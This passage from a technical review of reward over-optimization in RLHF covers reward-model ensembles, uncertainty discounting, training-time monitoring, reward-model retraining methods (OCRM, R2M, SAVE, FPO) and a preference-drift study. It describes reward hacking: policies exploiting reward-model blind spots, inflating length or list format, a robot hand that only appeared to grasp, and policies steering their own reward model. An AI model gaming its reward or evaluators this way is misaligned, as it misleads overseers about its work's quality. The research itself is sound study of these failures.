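The penalty changes the choice only if its weight exceeds 0.79. The right weight depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, the variance would be a hundred times larger, and a weight of 0.5 would be enough to reject the disputed answer.

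The minimum is meaningful only if the models also share a zero point. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the model that gave 0.1 might simply score every answer to that prompt 0.7 lower than the others do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent such offsets by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

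In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles against a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree about that much. They used up to 12,500 samples for best-of-n. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. They found no over-optimization when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized variance among its scores. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimization with noisy labels, since one model that badly overrates an answer can still pull up the average.

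Over-optimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Gao and colleagues saw little benefit from a KL penalty alone, but a small one seems to work well alongside an ensemble.

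### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble of reward models detects an error only if its members make different errors. If three models all score a bad answer at 0.9, the mean and the minimum are both 0.9 and the variance is zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how often this happens, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when choosing from 16 answers, two models with different pretraining made different choices more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for replies from a helpful assistant. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that the other models scored low.

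Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better. In best-of-n selection, the summaries they chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. The larger model that judged the summaries was trained on the same preference data, so these figures may overstate how well all three did. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles with shared pretraining, which take less compute to train.

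Even varied pretraining left some errors. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. In the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

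Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This limitation is serious because optimisation moves the policy into those regions. It is a reason to prefer methods that measure how unfamiliar an answer is, such as the penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*, to those that measure only disagreement among ensemble members. But such a penalty would also discourage good answers that are unfamiliar.

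Developers tend to use less varied ensembles to save compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several small scoring layers to one shared network and takes the minimum score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty with only one reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to a network, resisted over-optimization better than ensembles of separate final layers. That fits the results on pretraining, since models that share more parts are likely to share more errors.

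Researchers also disagree on the best way to combine scores. Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked well, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the mean and the median, though the differences were small.

### Discounting rewards by uncertainty

A system can use disagreement to shrink a reward instead of subtracting a penalty from it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of disagreement. An agent keeps five estimates of each action's long-term value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_m, and three simulated annotators rate the reward, with standard deviation σ_h. With the settings of the main experiments, the agent ranks actions by

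score = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

If μ is 4, σ_m is 0.5 and σ_h is 1.5, the score is 1.33. The formula works only when μ is positive. If μ is −4 instead, the score is −1.33, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

Singha tested the method mainly in small grids where the agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares gave the agent 4 points each time it entered, although the true objective penalised entering them. In the smallest grid, an ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits late in training. Agents that measured both kinds of disagreement without acting on them made 13.5. Discounting by annotator disagreement alone cut the number to 9, discounting by disagreement between value estimates cut it to 4, and using both cut it to about zero. The main result is a 93.6% reduction in the largest grid, from about 4,290 trap visits to 274.

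These numbers are weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere. Singha programmed one annotator to be five times noisier at the traps than anywhere else, so disagreement marked the traps by design. A trap that all the annotators liked would have been a harder test. The paper also reports both 141 and 10 visits for the same large grid over the same number of episodes, without explaining the difference. In the smallest grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, the same as taking 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 each and never reaching the goal, so it may have learned to avoid the traps without learning the task.

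Singha also ran the method on two simulated walking robots. For one, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the new method stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a separate policy, trained with a penalty on jerky movement, scored 108. But a low return does not prove that the robot walked well, and no people gave feedback in any of the experiments. The most useful result is probably the comparison between agents that measured disagreement and agents that acted on it.

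### What developers can monitor during training

Real projects have no gold score, so developers need indirect signs that the policy has passed its peak. The easiest signs to check are in the scores and the answers themselves. The average proxy score is of little use, because in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. Developers can learn more by comparing the whole distribution of new scores with the scores of the answers in the human comparison data. If many new answers score higher than anything in that data, the reward model is extrapolating. Developers should also check the highest scores separately, since heavy-tailed errors can be confined to a few answers.

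Simple counts of length, lists or copied text can reveal a change in style, and they would have caught the rise in lists from 8% to 50%. But they only detect changes in features that somebody chose to count. A policy might become more confident in false statements while its answers keep the same length, format and range of scores. The counts also change when answers improve, so a change doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to read the answers.

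Developers can monitor for this problem by measuring how much several reward models disagree, which doesn't require a list of suspicious features. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. This method misses errors that all the models share. It may also become less useful if the training reward penalizes disagreement, because the policy then learns to produce answers on which those models agree. To reduce this risk, developers can keep one or two reward models out of the training reward and use them only for monitoring.

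An independent check requires a judge whose errors differ from the reward model's. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more over-optimization, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from the original model. A judge trained on the same comparisons can miss a decline because it has learned the same mistaken preferences.

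People can also read the answers to look for faults. If one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, a random sample of 100 will include a faulty one only about 10% of the time. If the reward model ranks such answers near the top, reading the 100 highest-scoring answers out of many thousands is much more likely to expose the fault. Reviewers also need to read some random answers, because reading only the top ones would miss faulty answers with ordinary scores and good answers that the reward model scored too low.

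Human ratings at a few points in training could also help predict the peak. In the best-of-n formula, the gain divided by d is α − βd, a straight line. If people's ratings showed a gain of 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.96 at d = 1.6, the line would give α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the peak at d = 2. If the second rating were 0.90, the predicted peak would move to 1.7. Because small rating errors can shift the prediction this much, developers would need many ratings at each point and should stop well before the predicted peak.

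All these human checks assume that people can recognise a good answer. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. People had approved this behaviour, and they would probably have approved it again if asked to review the highest-scoring examples from the same viewpoint.

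## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Monitoring can show that the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data, but it doesn't fix the reward model. Developers can update the reward model by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers, letting it learn from the policy, or asking people for new comparisons.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

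Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model's answers are about 100 words long, and that an answer with x hundred extra words is better than those by

true gain = 2x − x²

The gain peaks at 1 with 100 extra words and falls back to 0 with 200. Suppose also that the reward model can only score length linearly, as w·x, so training fits a single number, w.

When people compare two of the original model's answers, x is close to 0 for both and the slightly longer answer is better, so w comes out at about 2. Later in training, the policy writes 150 extra words, so x = 1.5. The longer of two answers around that length is worse, and the best w is the slope of the curve there, 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. Another million comparisons of the original answers wouldn't correct w, because they would only bring it closer to 2.

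Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument in general. They compare two reward models by their average Bradley–Terry penalty on the current policy's answers:

penalty of the best fit to old answers ≥ penalty of the best fit to current answers

The two sides are normally equal only at the first policy update. After that, the fixed reward model is an inconsistent estimate of the one the policy needs, meaning that it does not approach the right one as the data grow. The direction in which it pushes the policy is generally inconsistent too. RLHF may therefore not reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

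The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could fit the curve 2x − x², enough comparisons of the original answers would determine the whole curve, including the part where it falls. A large network can fit far more than a straight line, so for large reward models a shortage of data may matter more than this inconsistency.

### Reweighting old comparisons

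Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), reuses the old comparisons but counts each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce that pair of answers:

weight = (new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B)

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original model to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the weight is 3 × 2 = 6. The full ratio also includes the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer A to B, but these cancel because they are the same before and after the policy changes. The preference probability cancels only if people would still make the same choice, and if their judgments have changed, no weight can correct the old label.

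Suppose that pairs of long answers make up 10% of the old data but 60% of what the policy now writes. Each gets a weight of 6, and each of the other pairs gets 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If the reward model's average penalty is 1.31 on long pairs and 0.31 on the rest, then

unweighted penalty = 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1.31 = 0.41

weighted penalty = 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.6 × 1.31 = 0.91

The weighted figure is the penalty the reward model would have on the current policy's answers, so retraining to reduce it focuses on the long pairs. This works only if the old data contain some long pairs. In theory a language model gives every answer some probability, but a one-in-a-billion answer is unlikely to appear among a few hundred thousand comparisons.

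Large weights also make the estimate noisy. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the retrained model's excess penalty that grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 6 instead of 1, it takes 36 times as many comparisons to reach the same limit. Real weights can be much larger, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). If each of 50 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the answer becomes 117 times as likely, and a pair of such answers has a weight of almost 14,000, so a handful of comparisons could decide the whole fit.

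To limit the noise, the researchers raise the weights to a small power, which brings back some of the original bias. In their language experiments the power was 0.001, which turns a weight of 6 into 1.002 and a weight of 14,000 into 1.01. A second adjustment reduces large weights further. As a result, only pairs whose probability has changed by many orders of magnitude count noticeably more or less than others.

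### What OCRM achieved

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so OCRM works in stages. In the language experiments, each stage retrains the reward model with new weights and then trains the policy on 100,000 samples. OCRM measures the KL penalty from the policy at the start of the stage instead of from the original model, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate there.

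Ackermann and colleagues first tried the idea on a policy that chose points on a plane, with a reward model of only four hidden units and no flattening. Under standard training, the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best reward in three stages.

They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short chatbot requests. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They also used the gold model to judge how often the trained models' answers beat the dataset's reference answers.

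| Task and policy | Standard RL | Best other method tested | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

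The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot. The first row averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. A separate test on summaries used GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It's less clear that the weights produced these gains. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time and OCRM 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model but measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. Stronger weights didn't consistently help. With two stages, powers of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave win rates of about 74%, while 0.003 and 0.03 gave 70% and 72%. The cleanest test of the weights would be to retrain the reward model in the same stages with every weight set to 1.

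OCRM also needs the probability of each old answer under the model that wrote it, which developers may not have if their comparisons came from several sources.

### Learning from the policy's internal states

Besides reweighting old comparisons, researchers can give the reward model information from inside the current policy. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* with the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token as it processes text. They found that hidden states in the policy's deeper layers were more alike for two answers with the same human preference label than for two with different labels. The more alike the states were, the closer the reward model's scores for the two answers tended to be.

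R2M adds a component that picks out relevant information from the policy's last layer and combines it with the reward model's summary of the answer. At first, the score depends entirely on the reward model's summary. The two count equally halfway through training, and the policy's information counts for more after that, unless the developer has set a minimum weight above half for the reward model's summary. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the added component and the final scoring layer, which keeps the computation low.

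R2M retrains the reward model without new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one scored lowest as rejected. It also trains the reward model to spread its scores further apart, because late in training the policy's answers become so similar that they receive nearly the same score.

Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised win rates on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%. Correcting for answer length reduced the gain to between 2.9% and 6.1%, which suggests that longer answers accounted for part of it. The win rate on summaries rose by 6.3%.

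Hidden states show how the policy represents an answer, which may leave out what people care about, just as the CoinRun agent's internal representation left out the coin. The self-made labels are a more direct risk. If the reward model scores a faulty answer 0.9 and a good one 0.1, R2M labels the faulty answer as preferred, and training widens the gap between their scores.

### Learning from the policy's own answers

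In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also train the reward model on labels derived from its own scores, but they use more of the policy's answers. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above this "anchor" become positive examples, and those below it become negative ones. Training pushes the scores of positive examples further above the anchor and those of negative examples further below it, then moves the anchor to the answers' new average score.

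Answers close to the anchor are the likeliest to have the wrong label, so SAVE leaves them out at first. It keeps an answer if

1 / (1 + e^−|score − anchor|) ≥ threshold

With an anchor of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.75, an answer's score has to differ from the anchor by at least 1.1 points. Scores of 3.5 and 0.5 would qualify, but 2.4 and 1.8 would not. The threshold falls during training until every answer qualifies. SAVE skips a prompt if all its qualifying answers are on the same side of the anchor.

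Wang and colleagues report that average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3, with improvements under three reinforcement learning methods. For policies trained with the improved reward model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.68% to 54.24%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

According to the SAVE paper, the policy's search for high scores leads it to answers that the reward model misjudges, and these are the most useful ones to train on. But finding a misjudged answer doesn't provide the correct label. If the reward model scores a bad answer well above the anchor, SAVE keeps it as a clear positive example. The benchmark gains suggest that the labels were right often enough to help on average. They're weak evidence about over-optimization, because the benchmarks use fixed comparisons rather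 than a policy that keeps searching for the reward model's errors.

### New comparisons in rounds

New human comparisons can provide labels that don't depend on the reward model's existing scores. In iterative RLHF, developers sample answers from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model, train the policy further, and repeat. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes this as current practice in leading systems and cites the developers of Llama 2 and Gemini, among others.

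Comparisons of the current policy's answers need no importance weights, and they can reveal faults that never appeared in the original data. In the length example, comparing two answers with about 150 extra words would show that w should now be −1.

Comparisons are expensive, though, and go out of date as the policy changes. A budget of 10,000 comparisons split over five rounds gives 2,000 per round. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so a model trained on only one round's comparisons would not be good. Developers can avoid this by training on the old comparisons too, but then the reward model has to fit older answers as well as current ones.

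Retraining more often can also disrupt the policy's learning. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by retraining after 100,000 samples than after 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect this is because each change of reward model forces the network that predicts the policy's rewards to start again. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, surveys rewards that change during training and says the relationship between the speed of these changes and stable learning is unresolved.

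### How the policy influences its own reward model

In iterative RLHF, the policy generates the answers used to train its next reward model. A similar loop arises in social media ranking, where a model's predictions alter the outcomes used to retrain it. Gauthier and colleagues treat the RLHF loop as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first by choosing which answers to generate, and the reward model responds by fitting the resulting labels as well as it can.

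A change in the policy therefore affects its average score in two ways:

full gradient = usual part + steering part

The usual part is the change in average score if the reward model stays fixed. The steering part is the change that comes from retraining the reward model on different answers. It equals the effect of the policy on the retrained reward model's parameters, multiplied by the effect of those parameters on the average score. Standard methods such as PPO follow only the usual part.

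In the length example, suppose that people always compare the policy's current answer with one from the original model, and that the reward model fits their choices exactly. The score of the current answer is then its true gain, so

w·x = 2x − x², and therefore w = 2 − x

The usual part is w, because one more unit of length raises the score by w. The steering part is −x, because retraining lowers w by 1 for each unit of length, and this change is multiplied by x.

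| Extra words | True gain | Usual part | Steering part | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A policy that follows the full gradient stops at 100 extra words, where the answers are best, while one that follows only the usual part of the gradient continues to 200, where its answers are no better than the original model's. The reward model is retrained at every step and always scores the current answer correctly, but it keeps overrating slightly longer answers, so its signal for how to improve the answer is wrong.

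Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They describe the policy as exploiting the reward model's blind spots while retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. In their more informal account, retraining may correct an error, but by then the policy has moved to new answers that the reward model also overrates. This second account fits better when the labels are accurate, because an accurate label lowers the score of an overrated answer. Retraining is more likely to reinforce errors directly when the labels come from the reward model itself, as in R2M and SAVE.

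### Foresighted policy optimization

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering part to each answer's score. The exact calculation needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for large networks. Gauthier and colleagues therefore use a simpler version:

corrected score = score − γ × (score − true value) × sensitivity

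The sensitivity measures how much the answer's score depends on the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The formula lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. In the length example, the sensitivity is x², and the policy stops at exactly 100 extra words with γ at 1 and at about 118 with γ at 0.5. The choice of γ therefore matters, but developers can't tune it against the true value because they don't know that value.

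Calculating this correction also requires the true value, which is unknown. The "lookahead" version replaces the unknown error with the change in score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating it. Suppose one answer's score has fallen from 3.4 to 3.0 and another's has risen from 2.7 to 2.8. Adding each change to the new score with a strength of 1 gives 2.6 and 2.9, so the second answer now ranks higher. For comparisons between answers, this version similarly uses the change in the difference between their scores.

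The steering part can be harmful. Gauthier and colleagues show that it gives a bonus to answers that push the retrained reward model towards higher scores. This bonus is harmless in the length example because the labels are accurate. But if labelers can be fooled, a policy that takes retraining into account is also rewarded for answers that teach the reward model the labelers' mistakes.

### The toy experiments

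In the simplest test, the policy chose a list of 50 numbers, but only the first three affected the true value, which was highest when each was 2. The reward model was a weighted sum of all 50, so it couldn't represent a peak. With standard iterative training, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true value collapsed. With FPO, the policy came close to the best choice. Gauthier and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an idealised form of the standard process settles beyond the best point in the direction it started in, much as the answers in the length example become too long.

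The next test used ten numbers and a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the best choice and then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it. The pattern held across five runs.

Both tests gave FPO an advantage, because its correction used the true value to choose actions, while the standard policy had only the reward model's score. A policy with access to the true value could maximise it directly. The tests support the explanation of the failure, but they don't show that developers could prevent the failure without knowing the true value.

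The researchers also looked for conditions under which standard training would succeed in the second test. When they widened the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared. Training the reward model on all past samples instead of the latest 50 also helped, letting the standard policy approach the best choice. Using the latest 500 did not reliably prevent the failure. A larger reward model or a full record of past data may therefore be enough, and both are simpler than FPO.

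### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers, and the system picked the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. It then trained the policy on that answer, and the reward model on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama.

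Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the "true" preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the "true" preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

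The lookahead result matters most for practice because developers could apply that correction without knowing the true preferences, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each method also had only one training run, so the test accounts for variation between questions but not between runs. The lookahead estimate did, however, have the same sign as the reward model's actual error about 93% of the time.

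The frozen Llama, rather than people, supplied the "true" preferences, rating each answer by how well it could predict the text. The policy had started as a copy of the same model, so the stronger version of FPO favoured answers that the starting model would find predictable. Its advantage may therefore come partly from staying close to that model, which a KL penalty also encourages. Some of its answers gave no information, for example on how much of the brain people use, and this may also have helped because the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods. The test compares the three trained models only with one another, so it can't show whether standard training made the original model less truthful.

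### How far the theory reaches

The derivation of the steering part assumes strong convexity, which means the reward model's loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Retraining then always produces the same model for a given policy, and that model changes smoothly as the policy does. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. Gauthier and colleagues checked their small network at 81 points in training and found that the loss curved downwards in some direction at every one.

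The simplified correction and the one that uses the inverse matrix pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. The simplification therefore seems reasonable in that network. But both versions are derived by assuming a single lowest point, so their agreement doesn't show that either gives the true effect of retraining.

The Llama experiment comes closer to meeting the assumption because only the reward model's final scoring layer was trained, which makes the Bradley–Terry loss convex. But this also limits how much the reward model can adapt, and in the toy tests collapse was most likely under that condition. A large reward model that developers retrain in full would probably be less prone to collapse, and the theory would describe it less well. Apart from the judging, the language experiment ran on one laptop in about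 ten hours, so it is weak evidence about commercial systems.

### What new human labels can repair

New labels correct the reward model's scores for the answers people compare. They may also correct the direction the policy moves next, depending partly on which answers are compared. In the length example, people always compared the current answer with the original model's answer, so the labels measured the current answer's total gain but not whether a longer answer would be better or worse. If people instead compared two current answers of slightly different lengths, the reward model would learn w = 2 − 2x. Even a policy that follows only the usual part would then stop at 100 extra words.

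Developers can get more from the same number of labels by including varied answers from the current policy, especially some that go further in the direction training is moving. This helps only if the answers differ in the feature that is going wrong. If they all make the same unsupported claim, people comparing them can't prefer an answer without it.

New labels also can't correct the labellers' own mistakes. In the case of the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, each round of retraining would fit the reward model more closely to people's mistaken approval. None of the experiments on OCRM or FPO used new human labels, so they don't show how well iterative training works with tired, inconsistent or misled labellers.

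Keeping every old comparison prevented collapse in the toy test, where the true value never changed. With human labels, an old comparison is useful only if people would still make the same choice.

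## People whose judgments change, in a kidney allocation study

People don't always make the same choice when asked the same question again. If their judgment has changed, which is called preference drift, an objective learned from their old choices is out of date, and developers who ignore the drift leave the system pursuing what people used to want. But people also change an answer because they are tired or distracted, or because the case is so close that they could go either way. Developers who mistake this noise for drift may replace a sound objective with a worse one.

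In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how much moral judgments change over a few days. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney.

### Asking the same question ten times

The researchers described each patient by eight features: child dependants, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. People could take part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, with 60 comparisons in each. Most comparisons were random, but six appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished the study saw each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise.

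The six repeated cases varied in difficulty. In the easiest two, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. In the hardest two, each patient was better on four. For example, one patient had waited nine years instead of seven, could work longer hours and had no violent crimes, while the other had two convictions but had more children and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

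Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one patient was certain to reject the kidney. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated case, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. On average, people gave the other answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often in harder cases. Stability was also lower among people who weighed more features and, though this link was weaker, among those who took longer to answer.

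Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the changes were not just random noise, but the link with difficulty doesn't establish this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a fixed preference also changes answers at random, and does so more often when the two patients' scores are close. The person picks the lower-scoring patient 6% of the time when the scores differ by 2.75 points, and 20% of the time when they differ by 1.39. An unchanged preference could therefore produce the whole observed range.

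The stability score also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Someone who picked patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8 whether the two exceptions came in different sessions, which looks like noise, or both in the last session, which looks more like a change of mind.

### Changes in the rule behind the answers

To look for changes of mind, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model gives every feature a weight, and it serves as an estimate of the rule the person was using. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and corrected their agreement for chance:

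model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the model stability is 0.70.

Two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ somewhat even if the person's rule never changes. This may partly explain why people with unstable answers also tended to have unstable models (the correlation was 0.65). The models also differed more when the sessions were further apart, which is better evidence of real change because noise should be the same whatever the gap. However, that correlation was weak, at −0.12.

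Keswani and colleagues split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure. "Unstable" therefore means less stable than the typical participant.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models across sessions | People | What happened to their rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complex and became simpler |
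| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stayed complex, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stayed complex, while the weights shifted |

A rule counts as simple here if a few features account for most of its decisions. In the first two groups, people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. In the third group, people kept weighing many features in much the same way, so their changed answers look like random variation around a stable but complicated rule. People in the last group gave features noticeably different weights from one session to the next. They also answered faster than those in the third group, which may mean they thought less about each case.

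### What the changes did to predictions

The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict people's choices. Two were small neural networks trained separately for each person, one of which used the Bradley–Terry formula. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. The Bradley–Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group with unstable answers and unstable models than in the group where both were stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, but its error rates were higher in every group.

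Part of this gap comes from people's inconsistency, not from a failure to learn what they want. If someone departs from their usual judgment 20% of the time, a model that has learned that judgment perfectly will still be marked wrong on those answers.

Keswani and colleagues also trained the Bradley–Terry network on one session and tested it on the later ones. In the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was significant for training data from the first, third and fourth sessions, and just missed significance for the second (p = 0.06). Noise alone would raise the error rate by a constant amount, so a growing error suggests that people's rules were changing. The cause is unclear, because people who grow more tired from session to session would produce the same pattern.

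### What developers should do about each kind of change

Developers should respond differently depending on why people's answers changed, though the choices look the same either way. If people simplify their rules because they are tired, their earlier answers are the better guide, and the system should ignore the change. But people also work out what they think by making choices. If someone started with eight considerations and decided after 100 cases that life years matter most, their later answers reflect more thought.

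When people's answers vary around a settled rule, the rule itself hasn't changed, so developers can train on all of their answers, old and new, with a method that tolerates noisy labels. When people's weights keep shifting, the researchers suggest presenting more cases until a settled view forms, or showing people their inconsistent answers. Both options take more of people's time, but training on their latest answers would make the system's judgments just as unstable.

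Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted rules among people with the most stable answers, who relied on few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance. The mismatch may arise because people describe how they think they ought to choose. Keswani and colleagues still conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a preference changed, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

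The study has several limits. The cases were hypothetical and the participants were not doctors, so careless answers affected no real patients. Those who finished all five sessions took about eight days on average, and the whole study lasted at most two weeks, which is too short to observe how views change over years. A weighted sum of eight features is also a simple model, so a consistent but more complicated rule may look like noise. Two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more patient than most.

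### Discounting old comparisons

If newer answers are the better guide, developers can give them more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add this to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

r(answer) = τ × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

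The constant τ sets the scale. Training then applies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty to these rewards. The new version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's penalty by a discount γ raised to the power of its age:

loss = −sum over comparisons of γ^age × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function. The newest comparisons have an age of zero, so they count in full. With a discount of 0.95 a month, a comparison's weight falls to 0.95^10, or about 60%, after ten months and to 29% after two years.

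Suppose people compare the same number of answers every month for many years, and then everyone's preferences reverse. The table shows how long the new comparisons take to outweigh the old ones. The last column, (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), shows how many months of equally weighted comparisons would average out noise as well as the discounted data do.

| Discount per month | Weight at ten months old | Months until new comparisons hold half the weight | Equivalent months of data |
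|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 | 199 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13.5 | 39 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 1.9 | 5.7 |

With a discount of 0.99, the system would follow the old preferences for almost six years. With 0.70, it would switch in two months, but its training data would be equivalent to less than six months of comparisons, or about 1,100 at 200 a month. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

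Son and colleagues derive a discount for a simplified class of policies:

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

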